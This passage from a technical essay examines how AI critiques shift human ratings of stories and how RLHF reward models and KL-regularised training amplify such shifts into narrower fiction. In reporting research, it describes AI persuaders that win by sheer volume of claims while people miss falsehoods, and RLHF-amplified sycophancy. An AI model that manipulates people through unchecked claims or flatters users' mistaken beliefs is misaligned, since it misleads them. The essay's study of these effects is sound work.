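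The majorities of annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions, and 81% to 87%, depending on the display, when they saw those labels as suggestions. The number of excerpts labeled as coming from people who based their vaccine decision on data rose from 4 to 19. Someone studying the labels would have reached a different conclusion about why these New Yorkers got vaccinated.

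In one group, the suggestions came from Llama 3.1 70B instead, and the majorities chose 65% of them. Llama's labels differed noticeably from GPT-4's, yet each model scored 0.79 on a standard 0-to-1 measure of agreement with the people it had assisted. Against unassisted people, GPT-4 had scored 0.47 and Llama 0.44. The human labels used as the standard therefore depended on which model had made the suggestions, and each model looked much better when its own suggestions had influenced those labels.

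The annotators gave little sign that the suggestions were influencing them. Most assisted groups reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task, and they failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the others did. They also took no less time, so they were not just clicking through. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not notably change how helpful they found the suggestions. A developer who asks raters whether the critic influenced them, or who treats rising agreement between raters as a sign of quality, could easily miss a strong effect on the ratings.

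Experts may be swayed by a model's suggestions too. In Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), *The LLM Effect*, four policy specialists sorted interviews about AI policy in India by topic. Their choices matched 44.0% of the topics GPT-4 had assigned when they worked without its suggestions, and 71.4% when they saw them. When the specialists drew up the topics themselves, the two who saw GPT-4's list settled on 12, most of them GPT-4's, while the two who didn't see it produced 27. Four people is a very small sample, but the shorter list illustrates the narrowing that people fear for fiction.

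These studies used suggested labels, which are easier to accept than a paragraph of criticism. The higher overlap also can't separate the suggestions that helped from those accepted too easily. With 20 labels to consider, an annotator may well have missed one that fitted until it was suggested, but may also have accepted a doubtful label because it was already there.

### What happens when the assistant is wrong

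Fact-checking makes the separation easier because the researchers know the right answer. In a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), paid raters judged whether sentences written by the Gemini model were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a judgement with a confidence level. One group of raters worked without the assistant, and nine other groups saw different parts of its output.

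The main results cover 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time. Unassisted raters were right 71.3% of the time on sentences the assistant got right and 61.5% of the time on those it got wrong. Showing raters the assistant's evidence, reasoning and judgement raised accuracy to 86% on the sentences it got right, but significantly lowered accuracy on those it got wrong, even though the instructions warned that the assistant could be mistaken. These effects roughly offset each other, so overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

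Raters who saw only the search results and quoted evidence did better, reaching 79.3% where the assistant was right and 64.0% where it was wrong, with no sign of over-reliance. Showing raters two opposed versions of the full output side by side, like a debate, also avoided over-reliance but didn't help them. The combination of a judgement with reasoning or a confidence level seems to have misled raters.

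A critique of a story usually gives a judgement and the reasoning behind it. When raters rely too much on critiques of factual answers, their mistakes can be checked against an answer key. Stories have no answer key, so if a critic persuades a rater that an open ending is a fault, the rating looks the same as one from a rater who prefers closure.

Jain and colleagues also found that assistance became less helpful as raters gained practice. On the full set of sentences, unassisted accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first wave of experiments to 82.7% in the third. By then, the quoted evidence no longer helped raters on the difficult sentences, and the full output with judgement and confidence made them significantly worse. Practice alone improved accuracy more than the quoted evidence had. A developer who compares new assisted ratings with older unassisted ones could therefore mistake the effect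 of practice for the effect of a critic.

### Whether newer critics pull harder

The experiments on entries, plausibility and labels used GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, all several generations old. If newer models persuade better, these results may understate a current critic's effect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that they do in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They note that early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than human communicators. Their experiments covered 18,978 text conversations, with models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

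In the first experiment, participants rated a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. AI moved their ratings 8.2 points further than randomly recruited people did and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, some of them world champions. After the debaters had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, the AI still moved ratings 4.1 points further than they did.

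Most of the AI's lead over the coached debaters seems to have come from how much it said. It wrote 294 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 claims and its lead disappeared. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other party had made things up.

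This suggests that the length of a critique of fiction matters at least as much as how new the model is. Two sentences from a new model may sway a rater no more than two sentences from a person, but two pages with thirty remarks about particular scenes could sway the rater a good deal, and few raters will check that many remarks against the story. The older results therefore probably understate the effect of a long, detailed critique from a current model, though nobody has measured by how much.

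The comparison is also loose because the models in these conversations had instructions to persuade, could answer objections, and discussed policy. The effect faded from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. That fading matters little here, because raters record their preferences within minutes of reading the critique, and those preferences stay in the dataset.

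### A randomised test with four groups

A developer can't tell from these figures how far a given critic will move ratings of stories, and has to measure it by randomly assigning raters to four groups and giving every group the same pairs of stories. The first group reads the stories and chooses. The second writes down its own reasons before choosing. The third reads critiques from critic A, which the developer plans to use, before choosing, and the fourth does the same with critiques from critic B, a model from a different family.

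The group that writes its own reasons controls for the possibility that thinking hard about a story may change its rating without a critic's help. In *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (Sathya, Huang and Cheng, 2026), 115 people each read one of twelve short stories by Gemini 3.0 Pro. They rated its creativity from 1 to 7, answered eleven questions about features such as plot, vocabulary and emotion, and then rated its creativity again. They saw no AI comments. Average ratings rose by 0.30 for the stories in a clinical tone and fell by 0.21 for the melancholic ones. Sathya and colleagues think that analysis helped readers appreciate technical control but weakened the emotional effect.

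The shifts are small, each story had only 8 to 11 readers, and no comparison group rated twice without the questions, so some of the change may be chance. If the change is real, any procedure that makes raters analyse a story will favour controlled writing over moving writing, whatever the critic's taste. A developer who compared assisted ratings only with unassisted ones would wrongly attribute the whole shift to the critic. Another comparison group should therefore give reasons for its ratings without seeing a critique, and write them in an empty box, because a list of questions tells people what to look for.

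Adding critic B shows how much the ratings depend on the choice of critic. Suppose that two stories are equally sound, and that raters lean towards the tidy one after reading critic A and towards the open one after reading critic B. Both groups read the same stories, so the ratings depend on which model the developer picked. If both critics push raters the same way, the unassisted ratings from the audit can help show whether the critics share a taste or have noticed a real difference in quality.

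Several design details follow from the earlier experiments. All four groups should work during the same weeks, since practice changes how people rate. The two critics should write comments of similar length, since longer comments may sway raters more just because of their length. Each rater should stay in one group throughout, because someone who has read twenty complaints about endings may keep noticing endings after the complaints stop. Lane and colleagues moved each screener between two conditions and adjusted for the order, which saves money but is riskier for a study of taste.

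### Planted flaws

The test so far measures the total critic pull, which combines the information effect and the taste effect. To separate the two, the developer needs some stories that contain a fault everybody would agree on, in a place the developer knows.

Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Help Me Write a Story*, show how to produce damaged stories in bulk. They took 326 very short stories and made three damaged copies of each. They translated one copy into German and back ten times, swapped two neighbouring sentences in another, and deleted a sentence from the third. With the originals, this gave about 1,300 stories, of which 978 were damaged. They used the stories to test feedback from eight models, but did not measure whether the feedback changed anyone's rating of a story. The same stories, or longer ones made in a similar way, could be used to measure that.

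The developer can plant the flaw in the tidy story for half the pairs and in the open-ended story for the other half. Call the information effect I and the taste effect T, both in percentage points, and suppose the critic leans towards tidy endings. When the open-ended story has the flaw, information and taste both push raters towards the tidy story. When the tidy story has the flaw, they push in opposite directions:

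change in share choosing tidy, flaw in open story = T + I

change in share choosing tidy, flaw in tidy story = T − I

Half the sum of the two changes gives T, and half the difference gives I. Suppose critiques raise the tidy share by 25 points when the open-ended story has the flaw and lower it by 15 points when the tidy story has it. Then T is 5 and I is 20, so most of this critic's effect would be the kind the developer wants, and the rest would be taste. This calculation assumes that the two effects add up, which becomes less true as the shares approach 0% or 100%. Pairs in which neither story has a flaw should therefore provide a separate estimate of T.

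A critic can only inform raters about a flaw it has found. Rashkin and colleagues had people judge, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether following a model's feedback on a deliberately damaged story would repair it. The average was 0.58 for stories translated into German and back, 0.38 for stories with swapped sentences and 0.37 for stories with deleted ones. The models tested, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are old, and a current critic should do better. Still, a small information effect could mean that the critic missed the flaw or that raters ignored a good comment about it, so the developer should keep every critique and record whether it mentions the flaw.

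On undamaged stories, people who wrote their own feedback were more likely than the models to find nothing wrong, and their objections were more often about spelling, grammar or coherence. The models commented more on style and on material to add or cut. People rated the models' suggestions for undamaged stories as less useful than those for damaged ones. A critic that must find fault with a sound story will tend to fall back on its taste, so those comments need particular scrutiny.

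Some automatically planted flaws do no harm. When a model called a story with a deleted sentence perfect, people agreed 42% of the time. Omission is also a legitimate technique in fiction. Unassisted readers should therefore confirm that each planted flaw makes the story worse. For a novella, a person will have to plant something subtler than a swapped sentence, such as a brother who loses a hand and later ties a two-handed knot.

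Someone should also check the critics' factual claims about the stories without planted flaws. Otherwise, if a rater changed a rating because they believed a false comment, the developer would mistake the change for a matter of taste.

### How many judgements the test needs

If the brother in the earlier example of the two island novellas keeps both hands, both stories are sound and differ mainly in their endings. The developer prepares many pairs like this. Without critiques, raters choose the tidier story 50% of the time. With critiques from critic A, they choose it 60% of the time, so the critic pull is 10 percentage points. If critic A said nothing false and found no real fault that the developer overlooked, most of this pull must be taste, apart from any share that comes from raters thinking harder.

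A shift of that size is easy to miss in a small sample. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of independent judgements that each group needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the critic had no effect, the test would detect one 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a true 10-point shift, at 80%. The middle bracket measures how much single choices vary by chance. The denominator is the square of the shift, so detecting a shift half as large takes about four times as many judgements.

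Four groups of 385 give 1,540 judgements, which is enough to detect the shift but not to measure it closely, since the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 7 points either way. Smaller differences need larger groups. If raters who write their own reasons choose the tidy story 54% of the time, they differ from critic A's group by only 6 points, and detecting that takes about 1,065 judgements in each of the two groups.

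All these figures assume independence, which would require every judgement to come from a different rater and a different pair of stories. In practice each rater judges several pairs. A rater who loves a firm ending will choose one again and again, so ten choices from that rater tell the developer less than one choice from each of ten people. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × r

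where m is the number of judgements per rater and r is the correlation between two choices by the same rater. With ten judgements each and a correlation of 0.05, the 385 becomes about 560. With a correlation of 0.2, it becomes about 1,080.

Reusing stories causes a different problem. All the groups read the same pairs, so an especially good tidy version in one pair matters little. But the critique may work better on some pairs than on others. If its pull has a standard deviation of 15 points across pairs, the developer needs about 470 judgements per group with 100 pairs, before any correction for repeated raters. With 20 pairs, the developer needs about 3,300, because adding raters doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from using few stories. Money is usually better spent on new pairs than on more raters.

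The analysis also has to account for this structure. Jain and colleagues used mixed-effects logistic regression, which can give each repeated item its own baseline instead of treating all the ratings as unrelated. For this test, the model should give each rater and each pair a baseline and let the critic's effect differ between pairs. Simply comparing percentages would make the result look more certain than it is.

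The cost depends mostly on the length of the stories. Sathya and colleagues paid raters £1.25 to read a story of about 400 words and answer questions about it. At that price, 1,540 judgements of two stories each would cost about £3,900. Most people would need more than two and a half hours to read two novellas of 20,000 words each, so the same number of judgements at the same hourly rate of £15 would cost roughly £62,000, before allowing for repeated raters or stories. It makes sense to run the full test on short stories and then a smaller one on novellas, where there is more for critiques to cover and for raters to forget.

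## Fitting a reward model to influenced ratings

Training needs a score for every story the writer produces, but raters only choose between pairs. Developers usually turn these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things by comparing them two at a time. It gives each story a reward, r, and assumes that the chance P of a rater choosing story x over story y depends only on the difference between their rewards:

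ln(P / (1 − P)) = r(x) − r(y)

The left side is the log-odds of choosing x. An even split gives a difference of 0, a 60–40 split gives ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, and a 90–10 split gives about 2.2.

The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that turns a text into one number. For each pair of texts, the training penalty is −ln of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.11 if that probability was 90% and 2.30 if it was 10%. Over many similar pairs, the total penalty is lowest when the model's probability matches the share of raters who made that choice.

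In the running example, raters who have read critic A's comments choose the tidier of two sound stories 60% of the time, so the reward model learns to score tidy endings 0.405 higher. Unassisted raters split evenly, and a model fitted to their choices would have learned a difference of 0. The fitted reward is therefore a sum:

fitted reward = reader preference + critic term

Here the reader preference for tidiness is 0 and the critic term is 0.405, but the reward model learns only their sum and cannot separate the two.

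The critic term can also reverse a preference. Suppose unassisted readers lean slightly towards open endings and choose the tidy story 45% of the time, which is a difference of about −0.2. Adding 0.405 brings it to about +0.2, and raters now choose the tidy story 55% of the time. (This assumes that the critic adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever readers think to begin with, which would need checking.)

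Mixing in unassisted ratings makes the critic term smaller but doesn't remove it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives the formula for a similar mixture. If a fraction f of the ratings comes from raters whose choices have shifted by δ, the average shifts by f × δ. If 30% of the ratings are critique-assisted and the critic moves those by 10 percentage points, the tidy share rises from 50% to 53%, and the reward difference is 0.12.

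### Why more raters don't remove the critic term

A developer who doubts a figure will usually collect more data. More data reduces the standard error, √(0.6 × 0.4 / n) for n independent judgements, but the estimate still converges to 60%.

| Judgements | Standard error | 95% range for the tidy share | Reward difference for that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 points | 50.4% to 69.6% | 0.02 to 0.83 |
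| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 57.0% to 63.0% | 0.28 to 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 59.0% to 61.0% | 0.37 to 0.45 |

With 100 judgements, the unassisted figure of 50% is only just outside the range. With 10,000, the developer would confidently rule it out.

Adding raters reduces the effect of personal preferences, such as a love of ghosts or a dislike of the present tense, because they mostly cancel out in a large pool. The critic's mistakes about particular stories are harder to average out. If it misreads a scene, everyone who rates that pair reads the same mistake, so the developer needs more pairs as well as more raters. The critic's general preference for tidy endings affects every pair and every rater, so adding more of either doesn't remove it.

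Raters who share working conditions may also make similar choices for other reasons. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* distinguishes this correlation from a shift in the average. A shift remains even if the raters are otherwise independent, while correlation makes the sample less informative without changing the average. In the paper's example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and give one rating each, with a correlation of 0.1 within groups. They provide about as much information as 48 independent raters, so the standard error for the tidy share would be about 7 points instead of 1.5. The example's values are illustrative, because nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters. If it is anywhere near 0.1, a developer could have a biased estimate and be far too confident in it.

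Agreement between raters doesn't reveal the influence either. When two raters choose independently, raising each one's chance of choosing the tidy story from 50% to 60% raises their rate of agreement only from 50% to 52%.

Some ways of cleaning the data exaggerate the preference for the tidy story. Suppose three raters judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice. The tidy story then wins 65% of the pairs instead of 60%, and with 21 raters it wins about 83%. If the developer keeps only the pairs on which all three raters agreed, the tidy story wins 77% of them, and the reward difference triples from 0.405 to 1.22. These figures assume that every pair has the same 60% chance, which real pairs won't, but the effect is still a good reason to train on individual choices.

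In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a more general result about raters' biases. They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They assume unlimited comparisons, which removes sampling error, and a Bradley–Terry model that can match the raters' choices exactly. In pairs where one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them, the reward then favours agreement on average whenever the raters' log-odds do. For story endings, the equivalent pairs have one tidy ending and one open ending.

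A few very strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones because the result depends on average log-odds. Suppose raters choose the tidy story 60% of the time in nine pairs, but only 2% of the time in a tenth, where the open ending is superb. They choose tidy stories 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative. A reward model flexible enough to fit each pair would give tidy stories a slightly lower average reward. One that could only add a fixed bonus for tidiness would match the overall 54% rate and give them a small bonus. The size of the critic term therefore depends partly on the reward model, so the developer has to measure it in the fitted model as well as in the ratings.

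Shapira and colleagues also tested several public reward models. For each prompt that contained a user's mistake, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Real reward models therefore contain unwanted preferences of this kind, though the test can't show how much of this came from raters.

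### Which readers provide the baseline

Measuring a critic term requires a baseline, and unassisted readers differ in what they prefer. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared how 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers judged the same prose. The MFA writers and three AI models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. Both groups then chose the better-written passage from each human–AI pair without knowing who had written which.

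When the models worked from a prompt alone, the MFA readers strongly preferred the human passages and the general readers preferred the AI ones. The paper reports odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82, each of which divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. This squares the ordinary odds, which makes the preferences look more extreme than they were. The ratios correspond to the MFA readers choosing the AI passage about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%. The gap was wider for ChatGPT's passages alone, at 19.3% and 62.1%, according to the Brazilian magazine Revista Bula.

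Three MFA readers and 19 general readers judged each of these pairs. A developer who put all their choices into one dataset would get a reward model that slightly favours AI prose:

| Choices used to fit the reward | AI passage chosen | Reward difference in favour of AI prose |
|---|---|---|
| MFA readers only | 27% | −1.02 |
| General readers only | 57% | +0.30 |
| Both groups, weighted equally | 42% | −0.32 |
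| Both groups, 3 to 19 as collected | 53% | +0.13 |

The sign changes when MFA readers supply about a quarter of the choices. The recruitment budget may determine whether they reach that share, since the study paid MFA readers $75 for ten quality comparisons and general readers about $15 an hour.

Pooling also hides disagreement within a group. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on writing quality was 0.41 among the MFA readers and only 0.08 among the general readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected low agreement among general readers because their tastes vary. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent this variety. If half of all readers love open endings and half hate them, the reward difference between open and closed endings is 0, the same as if nobody cared. A small push from a critic then decides which ending the reward model favours,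 even though readers feel strongly about it.

The baseline also affects what counts as a taste effect. Clichés explained part of the MFA readers' dislike of the prompted AI prose. If a critic pointed out clichés and general readers then chose more like MFA readers, a literary publisher might call that an improvement, while a developer making stories for general readers might call it interference. More data can't settle this, so the developer should decide whose taste to use as the baseline before measuring the critic's effect.

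The two groups sometimes agree. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on each author's complete works, MFA readers chose its passages about 58% of the time and general readers about 70%. The MFA readers evidently didn't object to all machine prose. They had also written the human passages, and although nobody judged their own, they may have favoured a style they shared with their peers. All the passages were short imitations, so the percentages may not apply to original novellas.

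### How well reward models predict story preferences

Fein, Russo and colleagues (*LitBench*, 2026) trained reward models on pairs of human-written stories from a Reddit forum for writing prompts, treating the story with more reader upvotes as the preferred one. They used 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer pairs for testing. Their best Bradley–Terry model picked the preferred story 78% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the off-the-shelf AI judges they tried, though newer judges may do better. A model they trained on examples from GPT-4.1 to write out reasons before choosing was only 72% accurate.

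Upvotes also reflect timing, jokes and an author's reputation, as Fein and colleagues acknowledge. They analysed which features predicted the winners and found that the forum's readers liked a character's inner thoughts, witty dialogue and stories that comment on themselves, but disliked long passages of world-building. A reward model trained on these votes learns the taste of one community. They also used their model to rank new stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, then asked 46 crowdworkers to choose between the top-ranked and bottom-ranked story for each prompt. The crowdworkers chose the top-ranked story only 56.4% of the time, a small margin for stories at opposite ends of the ranking.

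*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) took its preferences from a different source, expert writers' edits of AI-written paragraphs. The researchers treated each edited version as better than its original. Their best reward model scored 74% on a benchmark of 4,729 judgements, mostly by experts, while general-purpose models did little better than chance. When nine experienced writers compared revisions that the model had scored, they agreed with it 66% of the time, and 72.2% when its scores were more than one point apart on a ten-point scale.

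Fein and colleagues tested their best model on the same collection of datasets, and it was right on only about 52% of the pairs. On the edited paragraphs it did slightly worse than chance. Those texts are mostly AI drafts and revisions, so the poor result reflects unfamiliar material as well as different tastes. Still, it shows that 78% accuracy in predicting one group's choices is little evidence that a model can predict another's.

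Disagreement among raters limits how accurately a reward model can predict their choices. If raters split 60–40 on every pair, even a perfect model of their preferences would predict only 60% of individual choices. A reward model that agrees with experts 66% of the time might therefore be close to the limit or well short of it, depending on how often the experts agree with one another.

In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result on written reasons. Their reward model compares two continuations of a story, writes an analysis of qualities such as coherence and originality, and then chooses one. On 500 pairs judged by professional screenwriters, it was right 68.3% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a Bradley–Terry model of the same size, 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.

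Several differences could explain the disagreement with LitBench. Fein and colleagues had about ten times as many human-labelled pairs, which may have let a plain Bradley–Terry model learn preferences that are hard to put into words. The continuations in the other study came with an outline and character profiles, so a written analysis could check them against that material. Li and colleagues also trained their model further by rewarding correct choices, which raised its accuracy from 63.1% to 68.3%. Nobody has varied these differences one at a time, so we can't yet conclude that reasons generally help or hurt.

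Their method also shows how a model's preferences can get into a reward even when no rater reads a critique. The screenwriters had labelled more than 4,000 pairs. For the first stage of training, the researchers kept only the roughly 1,400 pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro made the same choice as the human regardless of which story came first. In the second stage, they added back the other human labels, along with new pairs that AI models had labelled unanimously. Even so, the reward model learned to explain its choices only from cases where Gemini and the screenwriter agreed, using explanations that Gemini wrote. A developer who carefully collected unassisted ratings could lose much of the benefit by filtering them this way.

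### Testing against unassisted ratings

Developers normally test a reward model on held-out ratings, which they collect in the same way as the training data but keep out of training. This shows whether the model has learned the pattern in the ratings. If the critic influenced both the training and held-out ratings, that pattern includes the critic's taste, and the model scores higher for having learned it.

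Story length caused a similar problem in LitBench. In Fein and colleagues' original pairs, the longer story won 65% of the time. They removed pairs from both the training and test data until the winner was equally likely to be the shorter or the longer story. To see whether balancing mattered, they also trained a small model on unbalanced pairs. It reached about 70% on the balanced test but strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs. On an unbalanced test, that preference would have looked like skill, since always picking the longer story would have been right about 65% of the time.

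Critiques should have the same effect, though this inference rests on arithmetic and no published experiment has tested it on fiction. If unassisted readers split evenly on pairs of sound stories, and critiques shift them to 60–40 in favour of tidy endings, a reward model that always favours the tidy story will match 60% of assisted ratings. A model with no preference about endings will match 50%. The developer would naturally keep the first model, which has learned more of the critic's taste. If unassisted readers instead lean 55–45 towards open endings and the critic reverses that, a model that always favours tidy stories will match 55% of assisted ratings but only 45% of unassisted ones.

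Accuracy can miss the problem even with unassisted ratings, because both models are right half the time on pairs where readers split evenly. A better test compares the share of readers each model predicts will choose the tidy story with the actual share. A model with the critic term predicts 60%, while 50% of unassisted readers choose the tidy story. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 190 independent judgements. That is about half the number each group needed in the four-group test, because the model's prediction is fixed and has no sampling error. As before, the test needs more judgements if raters or stories repeat.

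Assisted and unassisted ratings can differ because the critic has passed on its taste or because it has taught raters to notice real mistakes, such as a one-handed man tying a knot that needs two hands. In the second case, the reward model may have learned to penalise such mistakes, and it will be right when it disagrees with test ratings from unassisted readers who overlooked them. As in the four-group test, the developer therefore needs pairs without flaws to measure the influence of the critic's taste, and pairs with planted flaws to check whether the critic gave raters useful information.

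Test readers should come from the group the developer chose as the baseline and should never have worked with the critic. It also helps to add a random sample of ordinary pairs, because the matched pairs built around endings can reveal only the preferences the developer thought to test. If the reward model predicts unassisted choices much less accurately than assisted ones on the random sample, the critic has probably changed something else. The developer can look for it by reading the pairs where the model's predictions differ most from the readers' choices.

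## Training the writer and measuring the variety of its fiction

The reward model fitted to critic A's ratings scores tidy endings 0.405 higher than open ones, because raters who had read the critic's comments chose the tidy story 60% of the time. At one particular strength of the KL penalty, a writer trained on that reward also ends about 60% of its stories tidily, but with a weaker penalty it may end nearly all of them that way.

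### How training magnifies a small gap

Training adjusts the writer to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL(writer ‖ reference model)

The average covers the stories the writer produces for a prompt. The KL divergence is the average of ln(probability under the writer / probability under the reference model) over those stories. Beta is the penalty for each unit of divergence, in units of reward.

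The problem has an exact solution, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, take from earlier work. The best possible writer gives each story y the probability

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where π_ref(y) is the story's probability under the reference model, r(y) is its reward, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, training multiplies each story's original probability by a factor that depends on its reward. When one kind of story is compared with another, Z cancels. If every tidy story scores 0.405 above every open one, then

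odds of a tidy ending = odds in the reference model × exp(0.405/β)

Since exp(0.405) is 1.5, a beta of 1 multiplies the odds by 1.5. A beta of 0.5 multiplies them by 1.5², or 2.25, and a beta of 0.1 by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

| Tidy endings in the reference model | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27.3% | 36.0% | 93.5% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 69.2% | 98.3% |
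| 80% | 85.7% | 90.0% | 99.6% |

The middle row starts from equal shares, and at a beta of 1 the writer reproduces the raters' 60–40 split. Xiao and colleagues show that this match requires both a beta of 1 and a reference model that finds all the alternatives equally likely, which no real language model does. With no penalty, the model that earns the most reward gives only the response that most raters prefer, however small the majority. In their example, it always gives the response preferred by 51% of labelers and never the one preferred by the other 49%.

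The penalty permits such a large shift because the shift adds little divergence. Going from 50% to 98.3% tidy endings raises the average reward by about 0.196 and adds 0.607 nats of divergence over the whole story. With a beta of 0.1, the penalty is 0.061, less than a third of the gain in reward, whereas a beta of 1 would make it three times the gain. Over 1,000 tokens, the divergence comes to 0.0006 nats per token, so a developer who watches only the total divergence could easily miss that the writer has almost stopped leaving endings open.

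Diluting the assisted ratings with unassisted ones still leaves a large shift toward tidy endings. If assisted ratings make up 30% of the data, raters choose the tidy story 53% of the time overall, and training with a beta of 0.1 raises the writer's share of tidy endings from 50% to 77%. The effect is larger when the critic reverses a slight preference. Readers who choose the tidy story 45% of the time would produce a writer with 12% tidy endings, but if the critic moved those readers to 55%, the writer's share would be 88%.

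Small preferences also compound. Suppose critic A leads raters to favor each of five unrelated traits, such as tidy endings and plainly stated feelings, by 60–40, and the reference model includes each trait in half its stories. About 3% of its stories have all five. If the rewards add up, training at a beta of 0.1 raises that share to 92%.

Training would magnify a preference in the same way without a critic. Unassisted readers who really prefer tidy endings 60–40 would also produce a writer with 98.3% tidy endings. The critic creates the reward gap that training magnifies. If two kinds of story have the same reward, their relative shares stay the same as in the reference model, whatever the beta, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*.

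### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes the best possible writer under the objective, but developers often stop training before reaching it, which leaves the writer closer to the reference model. Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early reduces the distortion but note that it can't remove it, because training still moves the writer toward a lopsided target.

Some training has no KL penalty, so the formula doesn't apply to it. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, describe one such reinforcement learning stage in Olmo 3, an open family of models. According to Lambert's slides for a course on RLHF, learning from the model's own samples still favours solutions close to the starting point, so the writer need not collapse at once. But without the penalty, how far it moves depends on the length of training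 and other settings. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to the goal of maximising average reward. The penalty only counteracts that pressure, so developers have to tune it carefully.

Real rewards also vary among tidy stories. GX-Chen and colleagues emphasise that equal increases in reward multiply a story's relative probability by equal factors. At a beta of 0.1, if one tidy story scores 0.2 above another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other's by 7.4. The writer may therefore settle on a few particular tidy endings, such as a reunion at a kitchen table. The 0.2 difference could just as well be an error in the reward model, and training would magnify it by the same factor.

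Training can only reweight what the reference model already writes. If that model almost never leaves an ending open, even a reward that favours open endings may not produce more of them. Developers should count how often each kind of ending appears in the reference model's stories before training, or they may blame the critic for a shortage that was already there.

### Readers may already favour the familiar

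There is another explanation for a writer that narrows, and it needs no critic. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters tend to prefer familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They draw on psychology, where experiments have found that people like things more after repeated exposure and think better of text that is easy to process. As a measure of how typical a text is, Zhang and colleagues use its log probability under a pretrained model:

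reward = true quality + α × ln π_ref(y)

Here α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term, which doesn't affect the result.) Putting this reward into the formula for the best writer gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(true quality/β) × exp((α/β) × ln π_ref(y))

The last factor is just π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, so

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β)

Among stories of equal quality, training raises the original probabilities to a power greater than 1, which shifts probability from rare stories to common ones. Suppose the reference model ends the island story in four equally good ways, with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If α equals β, the power is 2, and the shares become 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%. This affects fiction especially because many different stories can be equally good, and training then favors the more familiar ones.

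Zhang and colleagues checked that the bias exists using 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings of AI answers to ordinary requests. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but the more probable answers still got higher helpfulness ratings. They estimated α at 0.57 using one pretrained model and 0.65 using another (each ± 0.07).

This is decent evidence of a bias in ratings of assistants, though the size of the bias may be different for stories. Even between equally correct answers, the more predictable one may also be clearer. The estimates use the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole text, so 0.57 can't be put directly into the exponent. Readers may also want different things from fiction. Participants in Tutone and colleagues' study rated stories as more creative when they found them novel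 and surprising.

Collecting more ratings won't remove raters' bias toward conventional text, for the same reason it doesn't remove the critic term. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that a reward model can estimate raters' preferences perfectly and still preserve that bias.

Typicality bias and a critic can change a writer in almost the same way, so a developer who sees only the finished writer can't tell which one caused the change. Suppose the reference model ends 60% of its stories tidily, and each kind of ending counts as a single item. With a beta of 0.1, a typicality bias (α) of 0.1 and no critic, training raises that share to 69.2%. With the same beta, no typicality bias and a critic that moves raters from choosing tidy endings 50% of the time to 51%, training raises it to 69.1%.

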